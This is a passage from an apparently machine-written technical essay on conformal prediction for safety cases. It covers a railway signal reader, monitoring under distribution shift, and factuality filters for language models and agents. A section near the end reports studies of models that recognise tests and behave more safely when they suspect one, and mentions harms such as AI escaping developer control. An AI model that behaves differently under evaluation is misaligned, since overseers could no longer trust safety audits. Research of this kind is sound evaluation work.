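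*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues that this rule, applied to suitable prediction sets, is the best policy for someone who wants a stated outcome with probability 1 − α on average. But a policy that meets this average may still include a dangerous action. Suppose the reader misses 5 aspects in 10,000 signals, which meets the target. If the function acts on medium at 1,000 of those signals, including all five that were misread, that action is wrong 0.5% of the time.

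Zhu and colleagues therefore require, for each action, coverage of at least 1 − α among the cases where the system takes that action. Ordinary group calibration cannot guarantee this because it needs groups that are fixed beforehand. Here, changing a threshold changes the prediction sets, which changes the actions and therefore the groups. Their algorithm calibrates one threshold per action, and they prove that it achieves the required coverage for any finite number of actions if the data are exchangeable.

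Zhu and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays labelled as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, with a 5% target. It was the only method that met the target for every action, and it made fewer critical errors than the others. It also chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the other methods never did. Its average set contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses, compared with 3.25 for the method with only an average guarantee, and they cite the small increase as evidence that their method is not excessively cautious. The chosen action can still be useful when the set rules out almost nothing, because the set includes every diagnosis for which that action is good enough. For the same reason, adding clear to the set {medium, caution} does not make the train's action any worse.

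A guarantee for each action does not ensure a low error rate for each aspect. Suppose 500 of 10,000 signals show stop, and the reader omits stop from the set for four of them. If the function lets the train proceed at 9,400 signals, including those four, that action is wrong 0.043% of the time, within the 0.05% limit. But the reader has missed 0.8% of stop signals, 16 times the limit. The driver-alert system by Luo and colleagues limits the second kind of rate, the share of unsafe situations that pass without an alert. The signal reader's developers should report both rates. Once they have frozen the thresholds, the actions are fixed, so they can count the errors for each action in the audit without a special algorithm.

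### When a driver reads the set

With an advisory reader, the driver chooses the action. The prediction set does not show which of its members is more likely, and Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use it.

People may use a prediction set to check a judgement they have already made. Some participants in an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. A driver who reads the rainy signal as medium and then sees {medium, caution} would feel that the set confirmed their reading, when it should have prompted caution.

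Other participants used the set to narrow the labels they considered. This saves effort, but it makes a miss more dangerous, because the driver may rule out the true aspect. Someone who does this might also treat the remaining labels as equally likely. For the rainy image, that would mean giving medium and caution 50% each, when the network gave them 71% and 24%.

Only the worst-case strategy matches the premise in the safety argument, and Hullman and colleagues point out that this strategy may not suit every use. They cite interviews by Lu and colleagues (2022) in which clinicians used prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky. A driver should use the sets in a similar way to rule out "stop".

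Experimental results are mixed. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that a well-designed conformal set is smaller on average than a fixed-length list with the same coverage. *conformal prediction and people* (2024) describes an experiment in which people labelled images with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten answers, or with a 95% conformal set. People were generally less accurate than the model, and a person with help beat the model alone in only a few cases.

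People may also have information that the model lacks. A driver may remember that the previous signal showed caution, which makes stop more likely at this one. Hullman and colleagues argue that even calibrated probabilities can be a poor guide if people follow them over such information. Another problem arises if drivers look at the display only when a signal is hard to read. Suppose those signals make up 10% of the total and the reader misses 0.4% of them. Its overall miss rate can still be 0.05%, but the drivers would be relying on it only for signals where its miss rate is eight times higher.

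Coverage therefore cannot support a claim about an advisory reader without a trial on drivers. Simulator tests could compare how often drivers misread a signal and fail to correct the error, with and without the display, including in staged cases where the set omits the true aspect.

### What to report beside coverage

Developers should report the distribution of set sizes, because an average can mislead. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 classes. One predictor returns a single answer for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest, while another always returns 100 answers. The second is useless despite its smaller average, whereas the first settles half the cases. For the signal reader, the distribution is not enough either, because a smaller set can lead to a stronger action. The set {clear, stop} stops the train, while {clear,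 medium, caution} only slows it. Developers should also report how often the sets led to each action, broken down by signal aspect and weather.

The fallback rate is the share of signals at which the function stops the train needlessly. Suppose it is 2% of the 19 signals an hour that do not show stop, which is about one needless stop every two and a half hours. A fleet of 100 trains running 5,000 hours each would make 190,000 needless stops a year. Roughly a quarter of all stop commands would be false, and drivers might start to cancel them without looking. Their failure rate would then rise above the 1 in 1,000 that the error target is based on.

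Stopping also needs a safety argument. A train can stop in a tunnel, on a viaduct, or so sharply that standing passengers fall. If 1 needless stop in 50,000 injured someone, the fallback would cause about four injuries a year across the fleet. The 0.05% target allows about five hazardous events a year, not all of which would hurt anyone. Lowering α further would enlarge the sets, and the extra stops could increase total harm.

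The developers also have to count signals the camera missed, because a detector that misses 1 signal in 200 already fails ten times as often as the target allows. If the function has a map of the line's signals, it can assume stop when it finds no signal where the map shows one. In the audit, the developers can check every signal on the map and count those where the function allowed more than the true aspect permitted. That count includes errors in finding the signal, in reading it and in the rule for acting on it. It leaves out temporary signals that are not on the map, which the developers have to record and test separately.

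## Monitoring coverage in operation

The audit counts errors on signals that trains passed before release. After release, lamps age, timetables change and lenses collect dirt, so the developers need evidence that the reader still omits the true aspect for no more than 1 signal in 2,000.

### What the developers can see, and when

At each signal, the train can record the brightness of the image, the network's probabilities and the size of the prediction set, but the developers need a label to tell whether the set contained the true aspect. The best source of labels is the interlocking's log of the aspect it commanded at each signal, which the developers can match to the train's position and clock.

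Some matches will be wrong, for example because a signal changed as the train approached. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, false misses outnumber real ones by two to one at the target rate, so someone has to check the stored image for every apparent miss. For a fleet of 100 trains, which passes about 27,400 signals a day, that is about 41 images a day. This check does not find misses hidden by wrong labels.

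Labels also arrive late. Suppose the railway exports its logs weekly, and a new type of lamp raises the miss rate tenfold, to 0.5%. The fleet misses about 960 signals before the first labels arrive. If drivers fail to correct 1 in 1,000 of these misses, the expected number of hazardous events is about one, compared with 0.1 in a normal week. Daily exports would reduce the expected number before the first labels arrive to 0.14.

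A fault on one train is harder to see. Each train passes about 274 signals a day and, at the target rate, misses one a week. A dirty lens that raises one train's miss rate tenfold adds just over one miss a day to the fleet's usual 14, so the developers need a separate record for each train.

### Conformal test martingales

A developer who ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year. A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by treating the check as a bet against exchangeability. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses one to decide when a model needs retraining. The steps below use the paper's formula, rewritten for nonconformity scores.

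1. The developers score each new labelled signal and compute its conformal p-value, p = (number of higher scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n. The n scores include the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. They start with a capital of 1 and divide it equally among three bets. Each bet multiplies its share by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. The bet with ε = −1 gains when p is small, which means that the new signal looks strange.
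3. Before each new signal, they take 1% of the capital and divide it equally among the three bets, so that no bet runs out of money for good.
4. They raise an alarm when the total capital reaches a fixed value c.

The rainy image's true aspect, caution, has a score of 0.76, and one of the nine calibration scores used earlier is higher. With θ = 0.5, the p-value is therefore 1.5/10, or 0.15. The bet on small p-values multiplies its share by 1.35 and the opposite bet multiplies its share by 0.65, which leaves the total at 1. A second p-value of 0.15 raises the total to about 1.08, and 20 in a row raise it above 100.

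If the p-values are uniform, each bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and places only fair bets has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that this rule is cautious. To limit the chance of a false alarm within 200 observations to 5%, the rule requires a threshold of 20, but a numerical calculation gave 11.2.

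The alarm's delay depends on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines when the score was a neural network's signed error, and 720 when it was the absolute error of another kind of model. A score that ignored quality and measured only the distance to the nearest training wine had a median delay of 29, but it would also react to harmless changes.

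The capital shrinks while the data remain exchangeable. In simulations, its median after a million such observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, so a later change would take a long time to detect. The CUSUM procedure solves this by restarting the bet from 1 whenever the capital falls below 1. Ville's limit on the probability of a false alarm then no longer applies, but with an alarm threshold of c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations.

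A more serious weakness for the signal reader is that the three bets respond to changes in typical scores, while the safety claim concerns the worst 1 in 2,000. If the miss rate rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the average p-value would fall by only about 0.002, and the bets would keep losing.

The developers can bet on misses directly instead. Each miss multiplies the capital by 10, and every other signal multiplies it by 0.9955. The bet is fair at a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 and loses on average at any lower rate, so a large capital is evidence against the safety claim itself. With CUSUM restarts and an alarm at 1 million, a train that meets its target gives a false alarm at most about once in ten years. If a train's miss rate rises tenfold, the alarm typically goes off after about 2,000 signals, or a week of running. The same bet on the whole fleet, with an alarm at 100 million, would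 need about three hours of signals, so for a fleet-wide fault the delay in the logs matters much more.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for alarms that respond to harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) has the same aim but uses only the model's inputs. Without labels, a method has to estimate the model's errors, and the estimate may fail under the same shift as the model.

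### Conformal blindness

The data can change without triggering an alarm. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with pairs of numbers x and y, where the average y for a given x is x/2. The score is the true probability density of y given x, which is the ideal choice for prediction and depends only on the distance between y and x/2.

When the averages of x and y moved from 0 and 0 to 2 and 2 after 10,000 pairs, y no longer matched the prediction, and the capital passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to 20 and 10 instead, the old and new points formed two separate clusters, but y was still x/2 on average. The p-values stayed uniform, so no bet on them could have detected the change, and the capital kept falling.

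The prediction intervals also kept their coverage and width, because the same scores determine both the intervals and the alarm, so the result is less worrying for marginal coverage than its name suggests. But a safety case cannot use the absence of an alarm as proof that the data are exchangeable or that the train is still inside its operating domain.

The p-values can also stay uniform after a dangerous change in which signals the reader misses. Suppose ageing red lamps make signals at stop harder to read, while new lamps make clear signals easier to read, and the overall mix of scores stays the same. The alarm does not go off and the miss rate is still 1 in 2,000, but all the misses may now be signals at stop. The developers need a separate bet for each aspect to detect this.

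In Hallberg Szabadváry's example, adding a score that measures how far the inputs are from their usual values made the change visible. Developers can also run several tests with different scores, but each test then needs a stricter threshold. It is still unknown how often such blind spots occur with neural networks, and an attacker who knows the score might be able to design one.

### Adaptive conformal inference

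Instead of raising an alarm, the system can adjust itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miscoverage level after each label:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises the level slightly. When the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer.

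"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" tests its method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a 90% coverage target and step size γ = 0.005. With a fixed level, coverage fell below the target for long periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected by chance. The four stocks in the main comparison were chosen because the fixed level failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks tested.

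The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. Over T predictions,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For the signal reader, with α = 0.0005 and the same step size, this formula limits the miss rate to 0.1%, twice the target, only after about 400,000 signals (four years of running for one train). The adjustment is also far too coarse. A single miss lowers the level from 0.0005 to about −0.0045, and each later success raises it by only 0.0000025. The reader would then return all five aspects for each of the next 1,799 signals, and the train would stop at every one for 90 hours of running.

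A smaller step size avoids this but allows longer runs of misses. With γ = 0.00001, the reader could miss 51 signals in a row before its prediction sets had to include every possible outcome. Average coverage would still reach its target eventually, because successes on other signals would offset the misses.

The method therefore cannot support a claim about one journey, about signals at stop or about the hazard rate next month. A reader that missed every signal at stop for a day, and then returned all five aspects for long enough, would still meet the guarantee. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calls this a critical gap for systems that must be safe while they run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. It drops three assumptions behind an earlier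 short-term result, including that the size of the shift is known, because none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a stricter rule, under which the number of misses may never exceed α times the number of predictions so far. At the signal reader's target, this allows no misses in the first 1,999 signals, so each of those sets has to contain all five aspects. Late labels lengthen this period, because the paper handles them by running interleaved copies of the method, each of which waits for its own labels. With labels a day late, each copy handles about one signal a day and needs 2,000 days before it may risk a miss, so the train would stop at every signal for about five and a half years.

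### Detecting a shift without knowing its harm

The COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested both alarms and adaptation on a real distribution shift. It covers eight classification tasks in a company's supply chain, with a 90% coverage target. The models were trained on records from before February 2020, calibrated on records from February to July 2020, and tested on later ones. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, depending on the task.

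Three standard shift detectors reported a change in all eight tasks, but the size of their readings was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (correlation at most 0.19). For one of the three, a reading at a fiftieth of the conventional threshold counted as a detection. With tens of thousands of records, such detectors will find nearly any difference, so an alarm is a reason to collect labels but weak evidence of danger.

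In the three worst tasks, where coverage fell by more than 70 points, the model's own uncertainty was misleading because its predictions became more confident after the shift. In one of them, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6. A monitor for the signal reader should therefore respond when prediction sets shrink as well as when they grow.

Adaptive conformal inference recovered 47.5, 71.8 and 60.0 points of coverage in those three tasks, but only the first still had usable sets, which contained about 30% of its 45 possible answers. In the second, the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. A railway signal reader that recovered coverage this way would seldom miss a signal but would stop the train at most of them.

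The study proposes the top feature's share of a model's feature importance as a warning sign that developers can check before release. This share correlated strongly with lost coverage for one type of decision-tree model (0.83 over the eight tasks) but only weakly for neural networks (0.43), so it is of little use for the signal reader.

### Using labels from the field

Developers can use new labels to recalibrate the prediction sets as well as to measure coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* describes a method that keeps the existing network unchanged. It uses part of a new labelled sample to train a second model that estimates the network's reliability, and the rest to calibrate the sets. In a test on tumour images, a tenth of them from an unfamiliar hospital, the method covered the images that the network handled badly more often than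 ordinary calibration did, with sets of similar size. Retraining the network on the same 200 to 2,000 images produced overly large sets.

The method depends on how good the second model is, which is a problem when there are few labels. At the signal reader's target, calibration alone takes 5,990 signals. The fleet passes that many in about five hours, but those signals would cover only one day's weather.

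Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use field data to update a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. If the system assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's. Each estimate includes an uncertainty that falls as evidence accumulates.

One test of the method used a network that detects people in driving images. Over all conditions, the network found 65% of 24,650 people. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and the method estimated its recall at 25%, with an uncertainty about a thousand times that of the pooled figure. Engineers can see from the separate estimate that they should restrict use in fog or collect more data there, which they could not learn from the pooled figure.

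Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. Suppose a reader misses 20 of its first 100,000 signals in rain, and then a fault makes it miss 50 of the next 10,000. The pooled rate is 0.064%, slightly above the 0.05% limit, although the current rate is 0.5%, ten times the limit. The developers should therefore calculate the rate over a moving window, such as the last three months. The method also assumes that the listed situations are complete, so it gives no warning about an unlisted condition.

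### A plan that an assessor can check

The table gives a monitoring plan for the signal reader. It assumes that labels arrive within a day and that 15% of prediction sets in the audit contained more than one aspect.

| Quantity | Sample | Alarm threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sets with more than one aspect, for each train | One week, about 1,900 signals | Below 12% or above 18% | Inspect the lens and check that train's labels first |
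| Scores, with one bet for each aspect | 1,000 labelled signals per aspect each month, in random order | Capital of 500 | Find the cause and decide whether to recalibrate |
| Misses, with one bet for each train | Every labelled signal | Capital of 1 million | Switch off the reader on that train |
| Misses, with one bet for the fleet | Every labelled signal | Capital of 100 million | Switch off the reader on all trains |
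| Misses on signals at stop, whole fleet | One month, about 41,700 signals | 30 misses | Raise the threshold and investigate |

Each of the five score bets has at most a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm each month, so together they have at most a 1% chance. The last alarm would sound in about 3% of months if the miss rate at stop were exactly 0.05%, and in about 97% if it were 0.1%. These figures assume independent misses, so the developers should also count how many trains and signal locations the misses came from. Switching off the reader returns the train to ordinary driving, whose risk the railway already accepts.

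The safety case also has to state who may change the threshold. Operations staff can raise it at once, because a higher threshold keeps every aspect already in a set and so can only make the function more cautious. The number of needless stops limits how far they can raise it. An automatic rule such as adaptive conformal inference can have the same permission, provided it can never lower the threshold below the audited value.

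A named calibration engineer can lower the threshold without reopening the safety case if the network, camera, score and operating domain are unchanged. The engineer has to use signals recorded after the change in the data, fix the rank in advance, and pass a new audit that an independent assessor signs. To choose the signals, Vovk and colleagues suggest running the martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a change.

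Each recalibration adds another chance of installing a bad threshold, as each extra network did when the developers chose among 20. A plan for 20 recalibrations over five years therefore needs about 12,000 signals for each one instead of 5,990.

A new camera, a new lamp type, a retrained network, a wider operating domain or a second miss alarm within a year of recalibration should reopen the safety case. So should any plan to let the network adjust itself in service. The martingale assumes exchangeable scores, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions that assumption when the model under test produces the scores while it is still learning.

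## Applying the method to language models and agents

The signal reader has only five possible answers, so its software can compare each one with a threshold. A language model can answer a question in too many ways for its developers to score them all. The claim also changes because the component is now a model version together with its instructions and tools, the operating domain is whatever people type, and reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is wrong.

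Suppose the railway also has a log assistant, a language model that summarises fault reports about the signal reader's cameras for maintenance engineers. A summary counts as an error if it contains any false claim.

### Removing doubtful claims

A vague statement is easier to get right than a precise one. For example, "the train was late" is true whether the train was 5 minutes late or 50. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use this to treat an answer as a prediction set. The set contains every statement that implies the answer, so the answer is correct exactly when the full truth is in the set. Deleting a detail makes the set larger. An empty answer corresponds to the set of all statements, which always contains the truth but is uninformative.

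Their method, called conformal factuality, has five steps:

1. The developers collect n prompts, run the model on each one, and split every answer into separate claims.
2. They score each claim for how likely it is to be true. One score that worked well came from running the same prompt five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim.
3. People check every claim. For each answer, the developers find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true.
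4. They sort these n thresholds and take the k-th smallest, choosing k by the same rule as for images.
5. In operation, software deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and joins the rest into a text.

Suppose one of the log assistant's summaries makes four claims: a lens cracked on 3 March (in all five repeat answers), a depot replaced it two days later (in four), water had entered the housing (in two), and two other trains had the same fault (in one). Only the claim about water is false. To remove it, the threshold must be at least 3 repeat answers, which also removes the true claim about the other trains.

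If nine calibration summaries have lowest safe thresholds of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, an 80% target gives k = 8 and a threshold of 4. A 90% target gives k = 9 and a threshold of 6. That 6 comes from a single summary, in which a false claim appeared in all five repeat answers. No claim can appear in more than five, so a threshold of 6 removes every claim from every summary.

The rank argument also applies here, so on average at least 1 − α of the filtered answers contain no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd-workers. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained. For questions typed into a search engine, it rose from 78% to 93%,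 and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it rose from 75% to 95%.

The average over 1,000 random splits of the data closely matched the target, but results for single splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That is roughly what chance would produce with 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing. Even if the developers use all 50 answers and set the threshold at the highest score, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5.8% of filtered answers contain a false claim. Establishing the signal reader's rate of 1 in 2,000 with the same confidence would take 5,990 answers. At ten claims each, people would have to check about 60,000 claims.

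### Empty answers and later versions

An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter can meet its target by deleting nearly everything. If the target allows errors in 10% of answers and 60% of answers are empty, up to a quarter of the non-empty answers may contain a false claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on systems that give the model reference documents along with the question. They found that the trade-off between correctness and content is severe at high targets. They propose reporting the share of non-empty answers and the error rate among those answers, and a safety case should report both.

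Chen and colleagues also found that larger models did not reliably give better claim scores. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat them with far less computation.

Other work aims to remove fewer true claims at the same target. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) trains the claim scorer for reasoning tasks, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several models. The filter can meet its average guarantee and still fail on some topics, so in 2024 Cherian and colleagues proposed guarantees for separate groups of prompts (described in *Conformal Policy Control*, 2026).

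A system can also abstain from answering. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calibrates a rule for when to answer and builds prediction sets from several sampled responses. If none of the samples is right, the set can't contain the right answer, whatever the threshold.

### How well stated confidence matches results

The simplest claim score is the model's own stated confidence, but recent measurements show that it is unsafe to cite this directly as a probability. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used a version of the Brier score that covers only the chosen answer, where lower is better. Guessing among four options and always reporting 25% scores 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1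 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

A second audit, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), found that models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned to their answers internally. The overconfidence varied from task to task, so a correction fitted on one task may not suit another.

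A much stronger model made large errors in its confidence estimates on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They removed 13 for defects such as faulty statements or having already been solved by others. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of the remaining 87, and it solved 9 of them, or 10%.

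| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Selection may explain part of the gap, because a list of problems rated above 50% will favour those whose chances the model overestimated. The ranking was still useful, since the model gave a solved conjecture a higher chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

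Conformal prediction needs only the ranking of claims by stated confidence, so overconfidence does not break its guarantee. If the ranking is poor, the threshold has to rise to remove high-scoring false claims, and it then removes true claims too. A developer can therefore use stated confidence as a nonconformity score but should not cite it as evidence.

### When another model supplies the labels

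The signal reader's labels come from the interlocking, which has no connection to the network. Checking free text by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model to grade it. Chen and colleagues compared labels from one small model, gpt-5-nano, with human ones, then used it to split answers into claims, label the claims and merge those that passed the filter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates the score that filters claims from the function that decides whether they are true, and treats that function as an oracle, meaning a source of correct labels. The guarantee therefore applies to truth as the function labels it.

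The direction of the grader's errors matters more than their number. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates a model that compares pairs of responses and abstains when its confidence is low. One test reversed up to 20% of the calibration labels at random. The true error rate stayed below the 10% target and fell, because the random errors mostly made correct judgments look wrong, which raised the threshold for accepting a judgment. As a result, at 20% noise many versions accepted almost no judgments.

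A grader that shares the model's mistakes has the opposite effect. If both were trained on the same wrong maintenance manual, the grader will mark the model's false claims as true, and the threshold will be too low. The damage has a simple limit:

share of answers with a false claim ≤ α + share of answers in which the grader overlooks a false claim.

With α = 5% and a grader that overlooks a false claim in 3% of answers, the limit is 8%. The developers can estimate the grader's rate only by having people check a sample. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, they need 299 checked answers in which the grader overlooked nothing. To show that it is below 0.05%, they need 5,990, as many as they would need to test the filter directly without a grader, so a grader saves little human labour at strict targets.

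*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a sensible procedure that uses labelled data to correct the probabilities from several noisy graders, then applies split conformal prediction to a separate set of labelled data.

### Choosing a unit for prompts and tasks

Suppose the log assistant's developers collect 1,000 prompts from 20 engineers. Each engineer has habits, such as pasting in whole reports or asking about one type of camera, so prompts from the same engineer are related, like signals from the same train journey. For a new engineer, the lowest error rate that gives a finite threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, no matter how many prompts each of the 20 wrote.

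Changing the model also breaks exchangeability. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on claims from a smaller model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target only if they added enough, and many more answers were then empty.

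Agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, so it is harder to choose whether the unit should be a step or a whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that split conformal prediction at each step gives no guarantee for the whole task. Errors accumulate over steps, so with 50 independent steps and a 1% chance of error at each, about 40% of tasks contain at least one error. The agent's actions also create distribution shift, because an early mistake leads to situations that the calibration data may not include.

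Developers can treat each whole task as one data point, calibrating on one batch of tasks and auditing on another. If none of 299 audited tasks fails, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar tasks would fail. But next month's work may include tasks unlike any of the 299.

Having several agents check one another does not remove the problem. The same survey warns that agents built on one model may fail together, as the members of an ensemble can. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw that others had all given the same wrong answer.

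### Rare harms and models that recognise tests

Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models deal with harms such as mass casualties or a system escaping its developers' control. If the tolerable rate were 1 in 10 million tasks, developers would need about 30 million tasks without such an event to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, and someone would have to check each task. Conformal calibration cannot reduce that number, because at that rate its threshold is infinite with fewer than 9,999,999 calibration cases.

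The developers can stage dangerous situations instead, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test from signs in the prompt. The signal reader cannot do this, because its network gives the same output for an image whether or not the image is part of an audit. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, four open-source models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 78% to 81% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The leading commercial models also did well above chance.

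A model's ability to sort transcripts on request does not prove that it notices a test while taking it, or that noticing changes its behavior. *SayDo* (2026) examined both questions with a benchmark of hazardous tasks ranging from chat to robot control. Written reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with such suspicion were unsafe, against 39% of the rest, and two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. If suspicion caused the gap and arose in every audit but never in deployment, the unsafe rate would be 24% in audits and 39% in deployment. But suspicion may not have caused the gap, since the obvious hazards may have looked more like tests, and the benchmark found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

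Other evidence is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models often behaved more safely when they mentioned being tested, and other work in which adding or removing such mentions had at most small effects on answers. It also cites a finding that knowledge about tests may make models behave more safely even when their reasoning never mentions a test, so searching the reasoning for suspicion is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of every behavioural test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

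Even a small effect matters to a conformal claim if it falls on the cases that cause harm. Developers can reduce the problem by drawing calibration cases at random from real use, so that the model has no separate test to recognise. This works for common errors, but the sample will contain few or no examples of rare harms.

### A safety argument that depends on an accurate predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on a system that only predicts. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, calls the argument a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

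The predictor is trained to give the Bayesian posterior probability of true-or-false statements. Its training data separate facts from reports of what someone said, so "a newspaper wrote that the bridge is safe" is a different kind of evidence from a measurement of the bridge. The predictor is disinterested in the sense that training never rewards a prediction for its effect on the world. Before the system releases a prediction, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the prediction if the increase reaches a fixed limit.

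A predictor is dangerous if its releases, taken together, still raise the risk of that harm above a tolerable level. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. They group possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

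probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof adds up the groups, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. In one illustration, harming 100 users of a chatbot requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is a poor guide because one mistaken belief about what harms people could cause thousands of these errors at once. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and they say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

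They offer a simpler fallback argument that the system is safe in the limit if the predictor approaches the posterior as computing power increases and the guardrail would be adequate with the posterior itself. The table compares the premises of both arguments with what a calibration test could show.

| Premise | What a calibration test could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions approach the posterior | Stated probabilities match results on questions with known answers | A predictor can match frequencies and still be far from the posterior |
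| The predictor treats factual questions as factual | Probabilities agree across paraphrases and translations | Statements that nobody can check |
| The guardrail estimates harm correctly | Estimates match outcomes for common, mild harms if the system withholds some predictions at random | Rare, severe harms |
| The guardrail keeps total risk tolerable | Little, because each release can pass while the total does not | How small increases in risk add up |
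| R and C are small | Nothing directly | Searches of many trained predictors can refute this but not confirm it |

Calibration evidence bears mainly on accuracy, and even for accuracy, an average is not enough. If questions about severe harm make up 1 in 10,000 of the test, a predictor that gets all of them wrong changes the expected calibration error by at most 0.01 percentage points. The total risk also needs a separate argument. If 1,000 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues state that developers must check or assume the premise about total risk separately. They exclude misuse and the harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so a safety case for a deployed system would need further arguments for both.

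### Claims that conformal evidence can support today

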